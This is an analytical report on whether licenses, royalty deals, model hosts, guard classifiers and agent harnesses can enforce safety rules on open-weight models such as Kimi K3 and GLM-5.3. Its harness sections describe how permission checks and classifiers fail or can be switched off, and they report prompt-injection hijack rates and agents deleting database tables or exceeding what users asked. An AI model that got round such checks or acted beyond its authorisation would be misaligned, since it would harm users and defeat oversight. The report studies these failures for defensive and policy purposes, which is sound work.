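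The license in Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* lets anyone use, modify and sell the model free of charge. But a company that sells access to inference or fine-tuning needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. The blog Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

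The host clause leaves out a good deal:

- Companies that only build the model into particular features or a harness do not count as hosts.
- Companies that only pass requests on to someone else's host do not count either.
- Internal use is exempt, as long as nobody outside gets the model, its outputs or its capabilities.
- Customers who use the model through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners" are exempt.

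The exemption for certified partners makes certification valuable, because a large company can buy from a partner without negotiating with Moonshot. Moonshot could require partners to vet customers or run classifiers, and withdraw certification from any that didn't.

The published license does not require this. Its only rule about conduct is that users must comply with applicable laws and regulations. It lists no forbidden uses and does not require hosts to identify customers, keep records or filter requests. The rule about obeying the law adds little, because a software license is unlikely to deter someone already prepared to commit extortion. A criminal group that runs K3 on its own machines and keeps the outputs to itself would also fall under the exemption for internal use.

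Separate agreements could contain stricter terms. The data company Databricks hosts Kimi models, and its terms for customers who use them give some indication of what hosts pass on. Customers may not remove Moonshot's notices or build competing products with the models, and Databricks may suspend anyone it reasonably suspects of a violation. The terms list no harmful uses, though customers must also follow their general agreement with Databricks. If these terms reflect what Moonshot asked for, it used its bargaining power to protect its business. The terms show that a host can suspend customers for breaking a developer's rules, and it could do the same for breaking a safety rule.

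Moonshot released the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has its own license, but the safety measure Moonshot announced was in the training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Unlike a license term, the change affects every copy, including those that criminals download.

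### Could a royalty pay for enforcement?

In August 2026, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3-related services, according to a Reuters report relayed in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage and might come to nothing. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, stresses that a cloud host with $20 million in revenue has to negotiate but does not automatically owe a 30% share. Some smaller clouds had already signed revenue-sharing deals.

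The worked example about hosting shows what a royalty could do for safety. If many hosts compete and each must pay the developer 30% of its revenue, the price rises from 10 to about 14.30, because the remaining 70% must still cover the cost of 10. About 86 customers buy, and the developer collects about 367, which is better than nothing but far below the 2,025 it could earn with closed weights.

If the developer also requires every host to spend 1 per customer on screening, the price rises to about 15.70 and about 84 customers remain. No host loses customers to a cheaper competitor, because they all have the same extra cost. The developer collects slightly more, about 397, because it takes a percentage of a higher price.

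This is the best argument for enforcing safety through a license, and K3's prices offer some support for it. Willison found seven hosts offering the model on OpenRouter when the weights came out, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. 华尔街见闻 finds the matching prices surprising because the hosts have different costs, but it has no evidence that Moonshot set a common price. If hosts are not undercutting one another, they may have some margin to spend on screening. The prices could also be similar because the model was new and expensive to run.

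However, Moonshot would see little of how customers use the model. It can refuse a host a contract, but only the host can refuse a particular customer. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026) that the negotiators had not settled how to audit token counts or handle access to customer data. From token counts, Moonshot could learn how much people use the model but almost nothing about what they use it for. More detailed data might reveal an abuser who spreads work across several hosts, but many American customers would object to sending that data to a Chinese developer.

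Hosts below the license's revenue threshold also need no agreement, and they could attract customers whom the larger hosts refuse. Self-hosting K3 is harder because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts cited by 凤凰网 consider it unrealistic for most companies to build the infrastructure to run it. That makes switching harder for ordinary customers, but a well-funded attacker might still manage it, and anyone can choose a smaller model.

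### Revenue gives governments something to regulate

The contract between Moonshot and its hosts also gives the US government something clearer to regulate. Before K3, an American host could download a Chinese model and sell access to it without dealing with its developer. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argued that it was unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit this, because downloading weights might count as an exempt transfer of information.

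Much of that doubt comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. The act exempts trade in informational materials, such as publications and films. Stout notes that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the government's restrictions on TikTok in 2020, and expects an attempt to ban a free model file to run into the same problem. Another option, putting Moonshot on the Entity List, would restrict what Americans can export to it but would not stop them from downloading a model it had already published.

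Stout also wrote on 23 July that open-weight models produce no revenue for the government to cut off. Moonshot's license changed that for K3 four days later, and Interconnected argues that revenue makes regulation possible. An American host with a revenue-sharing contract is clearly doing business with Moonshot, so sanctions could forbid the contract. The Commerce Department could also block it under its power over technology transactions with companies from countries it classes as foreign adversaries.

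The argument is probably broadly right, but payment alone may not be decisive. The exemption for informational materials covers commercial trade as well as free exchange, so it might still protect a company that sold a finished file. The K3 agreements look more exposed to sanctions because they create a continuing business relationship, with shared revenue and perhaps audits and access to data. In July, after US officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Moonshot denies the accusation.

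None of this would by itself make anyone screen for misuse. Sanctions would mainly force American hosts to drop K3, including hosts with good safeguards, and their customers could move to foreign hosts or to other models. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its own chips, so companies outside the United States have a way to host the newer model without American hardware. The Commerce Department's transaction rule is more promising because it also allows officials to approve a deal with conditions. Officials could, in principle, let American companies host K3 only if the companies vetted customers for its riskiest uses.

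Those conditions would apply only to models whose developers ask for a contract. GLM-5.3 is skilled at hacking, but its license has no such clause, and neither do the licenses of many other models. A host that found K3's terms too burdensome could offer one of those models instead. Moonshot could also go back to a license like K2's for its next model, giving up the royalties and the legal exposure they bring.

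## Can the companies that host open models enforce safety rules?

A host can apply almost all the safety controls on its own servers that the developer of a closed model can, but it usually decides for itself whether to do so. GLM-5.3's license sets a condition for hosts that is closer to a safety rule than anything in Kimi K3's license. Blanco explains that a company selling access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers, so it could require customer checks or filters, though the license mentions neither. The threshold exempts all but very large companies. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has no such condition, and by 2 September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the full model.

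### What a host can do about one customer

Suppose a customer wants an agent to break into a company's network and wants to buy access to an open-weight model from a host. The customer first needs an account. The host may ask only for an email address and a payment card, or it may require identity documents and proof that the customer works in security. Stricter checks lose the host some sales, but a ban does little to stop a customer who can open a new account in a minute.

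The host can screen a request before using any computing power to answer it. The harness sends the history of the task with every step, so the host can judge the latest request against what the agent has done so far. The host also chooses which models to offer, and it can add its own instructions or limit how long a task runs.

The host can also screen the model's reply. This matters most for agents, because the reply is often a tool call and blocking it stops the action. For example, a request that sounds like routine security testing may lead to a tool call aimed at somebody else's bank. But services often send out text while the model is still writing it, so checking the whole reply first makes customers wait.

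If the host keeps logs, it can look for patterns over days or weeks and help investigators after an attack. It can also close a customer's account, which also ends the customer's harmless work there.

A host can therefore see misuse and refuse it. But customers can easily replace it, and it loses revenue whenever it turns one away.

### How well guard models work

Hosts can screen requests and replies with a guard model, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The guard model is separate from the main model, so it keeps working even if someone has trained the main model not to refuse.

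Meta's Llama Guard 3, a classifier from 2024, has 8 billion parameters. In Meta's own test on English replies, it wrongly flagged 4% of the safe ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful replies it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.94 out of 1.

Anthropic has published results for stronger filters on its closed models. In January 2025 it tested classifiers that check requests and replies, using 10,000 computer-written attempts to get dangerous information, mainly about chemical weapons, out of Claude. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised computing costs by about 24%. A year later Anthropic described a much cheaper design that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

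Small differences in these error rates matter a great deal because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a host handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful, and its filter catches 90 of those.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 39,996 | 0.2% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 15% |

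At 4%, the host cannot sensibly ban everyone the filter flags and would need a large staff to review the alarms, whereas a small team could review them all at 0.05%. Meta's 4% probably overstates the problem on real traffic, since test sets contain far more borderline cases than ordinary customers send. But a host that installs a published guard model without tuning it probably won't match a filter that a large lab has tuned on its own traffic for one narrow kind of harm.

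Screening adds a tolerable amount of computing when the hosted model is large. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to TechNode. An 8-billion-parameter guard model that reads every token once would add very roughly 8% to the computing, close to the 1 in 10 that screening used in the earlier worked example. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the same guard would add more than 50%.

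Requests about hacking are harder to filter than requests about chemical weapons because so many legitimate customers make them. Axios reports that when Hugging Face, a repository where developers publish models, was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with weaker safeguards.

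### What hosts ask of their customers

Together AI and Fireworks are American companies that specialize in hosting open models. Together's terms forbid customers to develop weapons or malware, or to generate illegal, harmful or deceptive content, according to the copy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service. Together can also end a customer's access at any time without notice or a stated reason, according to ConductAtlas's summary, and the site notes that Fireworks has reserved much the same right.

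These terms give both hosts enough legal power to refuse a hacker, but don't oblige either to look for one. Fireworks has also made privacy part of its product. The review site Wyse reports that Fireworks does not log or store customers' messages to open models or the models' replies unless the customer agrees. One Fireworks interface does store conversations for 30 days by default. Many customers want this privacy, for example because they handle medical records. A host with no logs can still screen each message as it passes, but it can't go back and look for a pattern across a month of messages.

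Amazon sells both open and closed models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, customers who use Claude there must follow Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries. Anthropic can require this because Amazon needs its permission to offer Claude. A developer that has published its weights can require only what its license says, which may be little. For example, Databricks's terms for Kimi models protect Moonshot's notices and business but list no harmful uses.

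Hosts differ in whether they filter by default. When Meta published the original Llama Guard in December 2023, Together let customers add it to their requests. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails also work only for customers who set them up. Microsoft turns on content filters by default for many of the models on its Azure cloud, though customers can adjust them. An optional filter helps a bank that doesn't want its chatbot to say something offensive, but it doesn't stop customers who are themselves causing harm, because they will leave it off.

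Some hosts advertise the lack of safeguards. Venice, an American service that launched in 2024, promotes its models as private and uncensored. Its customers include people who are tired of needless refusals, and most use of the service is presumably legal. Many hosts sell the same model at nearly the same price, which makes screening uneconomical but allows a host to earn a margin by offering something its competitors won't. Stricter rules at the large hosts would make an uncensored service more valuable.

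### Why so many users rent

Control over hosts would achieve little if most people ran open-weight models themselves. For the largest models, few can.

Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 as 1.56 TB of files. An accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large models, may have 192 GB of memory, so the weights alone need nine of them. Servers typically hold eight, for a total of 1,536 GB, so the user needs a second server, which also provides room for the working memory that each conversation takes up. Six of the newer 288 GB chips are enough for the weights.

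Suppose an accelerator rents for $4 an hour. Two servers with sixteen accelerators in total then cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month, whether or not anyone is using them. Hosts usually charge $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. A company that uses 100 million tokens a month, with ten input tokens for every output token, would pay a host about $410. Renting its own servers would be cheaper only if it used more than 11 billion tokens a month, and that ignores the engineers' wages. If 200 such companies share the two servers through a host, the hardware costs about $230 a month per company.

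But an attacker may need the model for only a short time. At the same assumed price, the two servers cost about $1,500 for one day. That would put off almost anyone with a casual interest, but it would hardly deter a group that expects to extort $50,000. The money may matter less than the skill needed to set up the model, and a capable group already has some of that skill.

Honest developers find open models hard to deploy and maintain. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a May 2026 survey, run with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them in a finished product that customers rely on, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers commonly complained that open models were difficult to deploy and scale, and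 about maintenance and the cost of infrastructure. Few complained about how well the models performed.

A bigger budget did not seem to help much with open models. Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData notes that a hosted service takes over much of this work. The survey suggests why developers would rent such a service, but it does not establish how many do.

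Among the hosts, Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, and Together says its traffic reached more than 400 trillion a month, according to Constellation Research. If these figures are right, either company handles several times as much traffic as Vercel's gateway, whose figures are often cited in discussions of open models. Together also says its traffic was about 30 billion tokens a month nine months earlier. That would be a more than 13,000-fold increase, so the starting figure may be a mistake or cover only part of the business.

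Fireworks says that over 95% of its traffic goes to models specialized on customers' own data. Such training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to, so tests of the original model may be a poor guide to how the specialized version behaves. Fireworks also has some leverage over these customers, because moving a specialized model to another host takes more work than switching between hosts of the same standard model.

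Small models are different because people can run them on their own computers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, needs only 16 GB of memory, so it runs on a good personal computer. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, from the company Mozilla.ai, criticizes an earlier OpenRouter report for finding that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing ground. These models run on ordinary processors and gaming cards, and OpenRouter's data leave out anyone who runs them at home. Mozilla.ai has a commercial interest because it sells a tool that tracks such use, but the criticism is sound.

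Nobody seems to have a reliable count of self-hosted use, and downloads are a poor substitute. By 2 September, eight days after the release, Blanco counted 94,403 downloads of the full GLM-5.3, 441,348 of Flash, and 74,544 of one set of compressed copies that need less memory. Some of those downloads went to hosts, some to people who never ran the model, and some to the same person several times.

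A host's ability to prevent misuse therefore depends on how capable a model the misuse requires. People can write abusive messages or a convincing scam with a small model at home, without any host knowing. An attack on a company network currently requires one of the largest models, which most people can use only through a host. Hosts' ability to prevent such attacks will weaken as smaller models improve.

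### From a shared service to bare chips

Hosts also sell ways to run a model that give them less control over it. Together AI offers a shared service, machines reserved for one customer's model, containers that run customers' own software, and clusters of chips to rent.

| What the customer buys | What the seller runs | What the seller can see | What the seller can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service | The machines, the software and the model | Every request and reply | A single request |
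| Dedicated deployment | The same, for one customer | Every request and reply, unless the contract rules out looking | A single request or the whole deployment |
| Dedicated container | The machines and the system that starts the container | Volume of traffic and use of the chips | The whole deployment |
| Rented chips | The machines | Account, payment, network traffic and power use | The whole rental |

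Contracts and encryption usually prevent a company that rents out chips from inspecting what runs on them, and few businesses would put confidential data on machines that the company searches. Without inspection, the company can hardly distinguish a model planning a network break-in from one summarizing invoices. It may learn of an attack only when the victim complains about traffic from its IP addresses.

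The options further down this table also require more money and skill, so the customers a host can monitor least are those best able to do serious harm. A host could at least refuse to sell containers to customers it has banned from its shared service. This would take little effort, because the host already knows which accounts it has banned and doesn't need to read anyone's messages. It would work only as well as the host's identity checks.

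### Knowing the customer

The US government has considered requiring cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Three years later, the department proposed rules that would require providers to collect names, addresses, means of payment and contact details, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

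The rules were still a proposal when Trump returned to office in January 2025. He revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had called for the part of the rules about training, but left the 2021 order in place. As long as the rules remain a proposal, cloud firms can decide how much to check. Large firms often make new customers apply before they can rent more than a few scarce accelerators. They do this to prevent fraud and ration chips, but it also slows down a new customer who wants sixteen right away.

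The proposal covers services on which customers can run software they choose, including rented chips and probably containers. It may well exclude shared services, where the host chooses the software and customers only send requests. This division is fairly sensible, since a shared host can screen the requests itself, while a company that rents out chips can check little besides the customer's identity. However, the proposal does not require shared hosts to screen requests.

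Identifying customers can help investigators find an attacker afterwards, and it may deter people who fear being found, but it doesn't reveal what a verified customer is doing. Foreign customers could move to providers outside the United States that don't have to identify them, and a criminal may be able to use someone else's identity. Providers would also have to check their American customers, at least briefly, to find out which customers are foreign, and most of that inconvenience would fall on honest people.

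### When the developer is the only host

When a developer launches a model on its own service before publishing the weights, as Moonshot and Z.ai have both done, users briefly have no other host to go to.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 25 August | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | 4 November | 11 days |

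The clearest safety work on Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights came from outside the company. UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The weights were not yet public, so unless Moonshot had arranged special access, the testers were using a service on which Moonshot could have blocked them. Moonshot published the weights four days later, on the date it had promised.

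Along with the weights, Moonshot released a technical report and some of its own software for running large models and agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Other hosts were ready to sell access when those eleven days ended.

Z.ai gave safety as its reason for waiting. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly done so. Ordinary customers could still buy access to GLM-5.3 from launch day, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions starting at $18 a month. Z.ai restricted the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners and said it had added safeguards against malicious requests. It also offered to scan open-source projects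 for flaws and published a record of 2,436 flaws its models found in 269 projects.

Z.ai had promised to wait two weeks but published the weights three days early. Its model card for GLM-5.3 explains at length how it ran its benchmarks but does not describe what the safety work changed. One user on Hugging Face complained that the new model refused more often than GLM-5.2, and another replied that for an open-weight model this was "not an issue at all". Anthropic's tests in September got past the safeguards at least 64% of the time, which suggests the second user was right.

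Moonshot did its main safety work on K3.1 Pro before the launch. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising throughout the later stages of training and traced this to security material in the data and the practice tasks. Moonshot removed that material, but this reduced the model's hacking ability only modestly. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot offered the model on its apps and its service for developers from the first day and promised the weights by 4 November. Neither Moonshot's announcement nor the news coverage explained the reason for the eleven-day wait for the weights.

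A developer has an obvious commercial reason to wait before publishing weights. In the worked example, a sole host earned 2,025 where many competing hosts earned nothing. If that is a month's profit, eleven days bring in about 740. Z.ai cited safety for its wait, but Moonshot waited as long with K3 without pointing to any safety work. Z.ai's explanation may still be true, but this suggests that about eleven days is convenient for other reasons. Waiting is one of the few safety measures a developer can make money from, so a longer wait might be easier to get than most other concessions. The main drawback is that a competitor might publish a similar model first.

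Delaying the release of a model's weights can limit harm during the delay, but it can have a lasting effect only if the developer has a chance to change the weights or withhold them. So far, none of these three delays has lasted longer because of what testers found. A developer could commit in advance to postpone the release if outsiders easily get past the safeguards. It could also release the model first to hosts that agree to screen their customers, and to everyone else some months later.

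Moonshot has set something like a condition for release, which Baptista (2026) quotes in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* as an aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months, but this rests on an internal test that outsiders can't check. The principle is better than a fixed number of days because it depends on what the model can do. But under it, an ability that the public can use only behind filters and account checks counts as already freely available. A hacker whom Anthropic refuses gains a great deal from the release of a slightly weaker model that no one can refuse them.

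## Can the software that turns a model into an agent enforce safety rules?

Even if every host refuses to serve a hacker, the hacker can still run the weights on rented chips, but an attack also needs a harness, the software that carries out the commands the model writes. Every action passes through the harness just before it takes effect. The harness can also access things a host can't, such as the files on the user's computer and the settings that determine what the agent may do there.

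### One command, from proposal to record

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to run a database migration, which changes how a database organizes its information. The model proposes a short command that starts the project's migration script. The script also deletes three tables, which neither the request nor the command mentions. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave this task to an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programmers.

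Claude Code first checks each proposed action against its permission rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading a file needs no approval, because it changes nothing. In manual mode, the programmer approves or rejects each file edit or command before the agent carries it out. In auto mode, edits inside the project need no approval either, because programmers can usually undo them. A command to the operating system could do almost anything, so in auto mode a classifier normally decides whether to allow it.

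The classifier receives the programmer's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. The classifier first makes a quick decision, leaning toward blocking. If it decides to block, it then reasons through the case at length before making a final decision.

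When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the programmer for approval.

An approved command may run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and which network addresses it can reach. OpenAI's harness, Codex, relies heavily on its sandbox. By default, the agent can work freely inside the project but needs approval to use the network or change files elsewhere. After a command runs, the harness sends the result back to the model and can keep a log for the user's employer.

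In the migration test, auto mode approved the command and the database lost three tables. Wu and colleagues then tried their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in a sandbox and gives a second model a short report of what changed. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the second model blocked the command and Caper restored the tables. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration part of the script.

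The database could have prevented the loss too, if the programmer had given the agent an account that could not delete tables. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing system Drupal, makes a similar point in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es). A model can write a database command, but whether the command runs depends on the agent's tools and permissions and on the access that the computer, network and database allow.

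### How often the checks work

People are bad at this kind of approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they read some things more carefully. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks turned off.

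In a study Anthropic paid for, 1,053 professional testers worked on a coding task and were at some point prompted to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with a company's real database, but the low stakes less easily explain why refusals fell during a session.

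Auto mode also makes mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, an agent that makes 250 tool calls would be wrongly blocked about once, which is tolerable because it can usually find another way to finish.

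OpenAI has a similar check called Auto-review, which looks only at actions that would leave the sandbox, so it cannot catch harm inside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that of a typical 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

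Both companies were testing their own products. Wu and colleagues, who tested auto mode independently, got worse results. They used GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model, as the agent on 682 programming tasks from a benchmark called SABER, in which an obvious way of doing the job causes harm. They also built 102 tasks that hide the harm inside a tool the user asks the agent to run, and paired each with a harmless version to count wrongful blocks.

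| Check on commands | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in a simpler harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode probably did so much better in Anthropic's study because the dangerous commands there were plain to read. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the danger was often in a script, and the classifier judged the command that started it. They also used an OpenAI model as the classifier in auto mode, so Anthropic's own might have caught more. They designed Caper and the hidden-harm tasks together, which favors Caper, but Caper also did better on SABER, which other researchers made.

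Caper cost about two cents a task and took a median of 3.2 seconds to approve a command. Its main weakness is that it can restore files but can't take back an email or a payment. Wu and colleagues therefore cut off the network while testing each command, but many real jobs need network access.

Part of the protection comes from the model itself. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether text planted in web pages and files could hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts worked against recent Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% worked even with the checks turned off. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% worked without the reviewer and 5.83% with it. In SABER without any checks, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of tasks, compared with 19.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash. A good harness is therefore most useful to people who use easily misled models, which seem to include some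 open-weight models.

### Protecting the user and restraining the user

All of these tests measure how well a harness protects its user. Anthropic designed auto mode to guard against an agent that is too eager, makes an honest mistake, has been hijacked by planted text, or pursues its own goals, but not against a user who wants to do harm.

The checks depend on trusting the user. The classifier looks at whether the user authorized an action, and Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI's reviewer approves somewhat risky actions if the user explicitly requested them. That is sensible when the user owns the files at risk, but not when the danger comes from the user's own instruction, such as telling an agent to break into a bank.

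Users can turn off Claude Code's permission checks, but the settings in a downloaded project can't. Programmers often download projects from strangers, and a project may contain its own settings for Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if those settings would turn off the permission checks, Claude Code starts in manual mode instead. Even Anthropic's strictest rules, to which auto mode never makes an exception, apply only until the user leaves auto mode or runs the blocked command by hand.

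Codex is even easier to change because its code is open source. OpenAI publishes the reviewer's policy with the code and lets each company or user customize it. This helps security teams find mistakes in the policy and adapt it to their own systems, but it also means OpenAI can't rely on the reviewer to stop a user who wants different rules.

Turning off a safety check in this software can be as easy as changing a setting, so the check stops hardly anyone who knows what they want and is willing to look for the setting. It also barely burdens honest users, who can turn it off just as easily. A check that is on by default might still stop someone acting on impulse, and it protects a great many people against accidents, since most never change their defaults. Newer releases of Claude Code, for example, start in auto mode on every plan.

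The two jobs also have very different incentives. A host that screens out a hacker mostly benefits strangers, while a harness that stops an agent from deleting a customer's database benefits the customer, who therefore has a reason to pay for it. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Those customers may have been more productive to begin with, but Anthropic was confident enough in the feature to stop charging subscribers for the classifier's extra tokens. Competition probably encourages harness makers to protect their users, even though it discourages hosts from screening.

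Buytaert proposes dividing legal duties along similar lines. Companies that build products would be responsible for an agent's permissions and for how they deploy it, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. This division would suit harnesses because their makers could meet the duties it gives them. But it would leave the misuse of open-weight models to the police, who often cannot find the user.

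### Harnesses that the user cannot change

An employer can lock the settings of a harness for its staff. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes how a company using Claude Code can forbid certain commands, stop employees from turning off permission checks and set which systems the classifier treats as trusted. Claude Code downloads these rules when it starts and checks for changes every hour.

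Anthropic calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because on an ordinary computer an employee can get past it without administrator rights. The protection is stronger on computers the employer manages, where the operating system can prevent changes to the settings file. If the download fails on a computer that has never received the rules, Claude Code starts without them by default. The employer can make Claude Code refuse to start instead, but then an internet problem could stop everyone from working.

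OpenAI (2026) describes how it restricts Codex on its own employees' machines. Codex must run in the sandbox and can contact only approved internet addresses unless someone allows a new one. Employees must log in through the company's account. The logs can record what employees asked for, which actions the harness approved and what happened next. A second AI agent uses these logs to help the security team investigate alarms.

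Such controls can work well because the employer has more than the harness: it also owns the computer, the source code and the database, and it can dismiss people. An employee could install a different harness at home, but would not have the company's code or data to use it on. The weakness is that employers write these rules to protect themselves. A gang that uses an open-weight model for extortion will not lock its own settings, and a company that wants to spy on a competitor can leave out any rule against it.

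A harness can also run on its vendor's servers, as Claude Code does in cloud sessions hosted by Anthropic. The user can't change the program there, and the vendor can inspect each tool call, keep its own log and decide which parts of the internet an agent can reach. The vendor could do the same if the agent used an open-weight model.

A vendor that runs the whole agent can enforce safety rules, in some ways better than a host can. Besides blocking a suspicious command, it can examine what a command did, as Caper does, and keep the agent off other people's computers. But users who dislike the rules can run a harness on their own computer, so the vendor's power depends on how much they would lose by leaving.

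### How much a harness adds

If one harness made models far more capable than any other did, its maker could set conditions for using it. Some evidence suggests that harnesses make a large difference. The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix 500 real software problems. Grok 4 solved 14 to 16 percentage points more of them in its developer's harness than in SWE-agent, a public one. Outside monitors have found differences of up to 11 to 15 points between harnesses running the same model.

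Most such comparisons run each combination only once, although an agent's score changes when it repeats the same tasks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured both this variation and the effect of changing the harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode (a full open-source harness) and mini-SWE-agent (which gives the model only a command line), and repeated many of the runs without changing anything.

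On the 45 hardest tasks, each of which would take a person more than an hour, changing the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run with the same harness. Changing the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gained little from the company's own harness, Claude Code. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs in Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant.

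There were exceptions. With Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others, probably because it does not ask the model to continue when a long reply gets cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks but less than 2 points above it on the larger set. A harness can suit one model and not another. That is a reason to test the harness and model together, but it does not give any vendor a general advantage.

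Other benchmarks from 2026 mostly agree:

- In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), differences between tasks explain 32% of the variation in whether agents succeed, differences between models 2.7% and differences between harnesses 0.3%. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 barely change across three harnesses, although a model called Inkling does worse in one of them by 5.8 to 7.5 points.
- *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) finds a gap of 12.7 points between GLM and DeepSeek models when agents try to make software faster, but only 0.1 points between OpenCode and Claude Code.
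- Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, find differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses with the same model, and only the largest is statistically clear.

Larger differences in some other studies may come from how well researchers connected each harness to the test. Liu and Han cite one harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Anyone who connects the harness fully can remove that gap.

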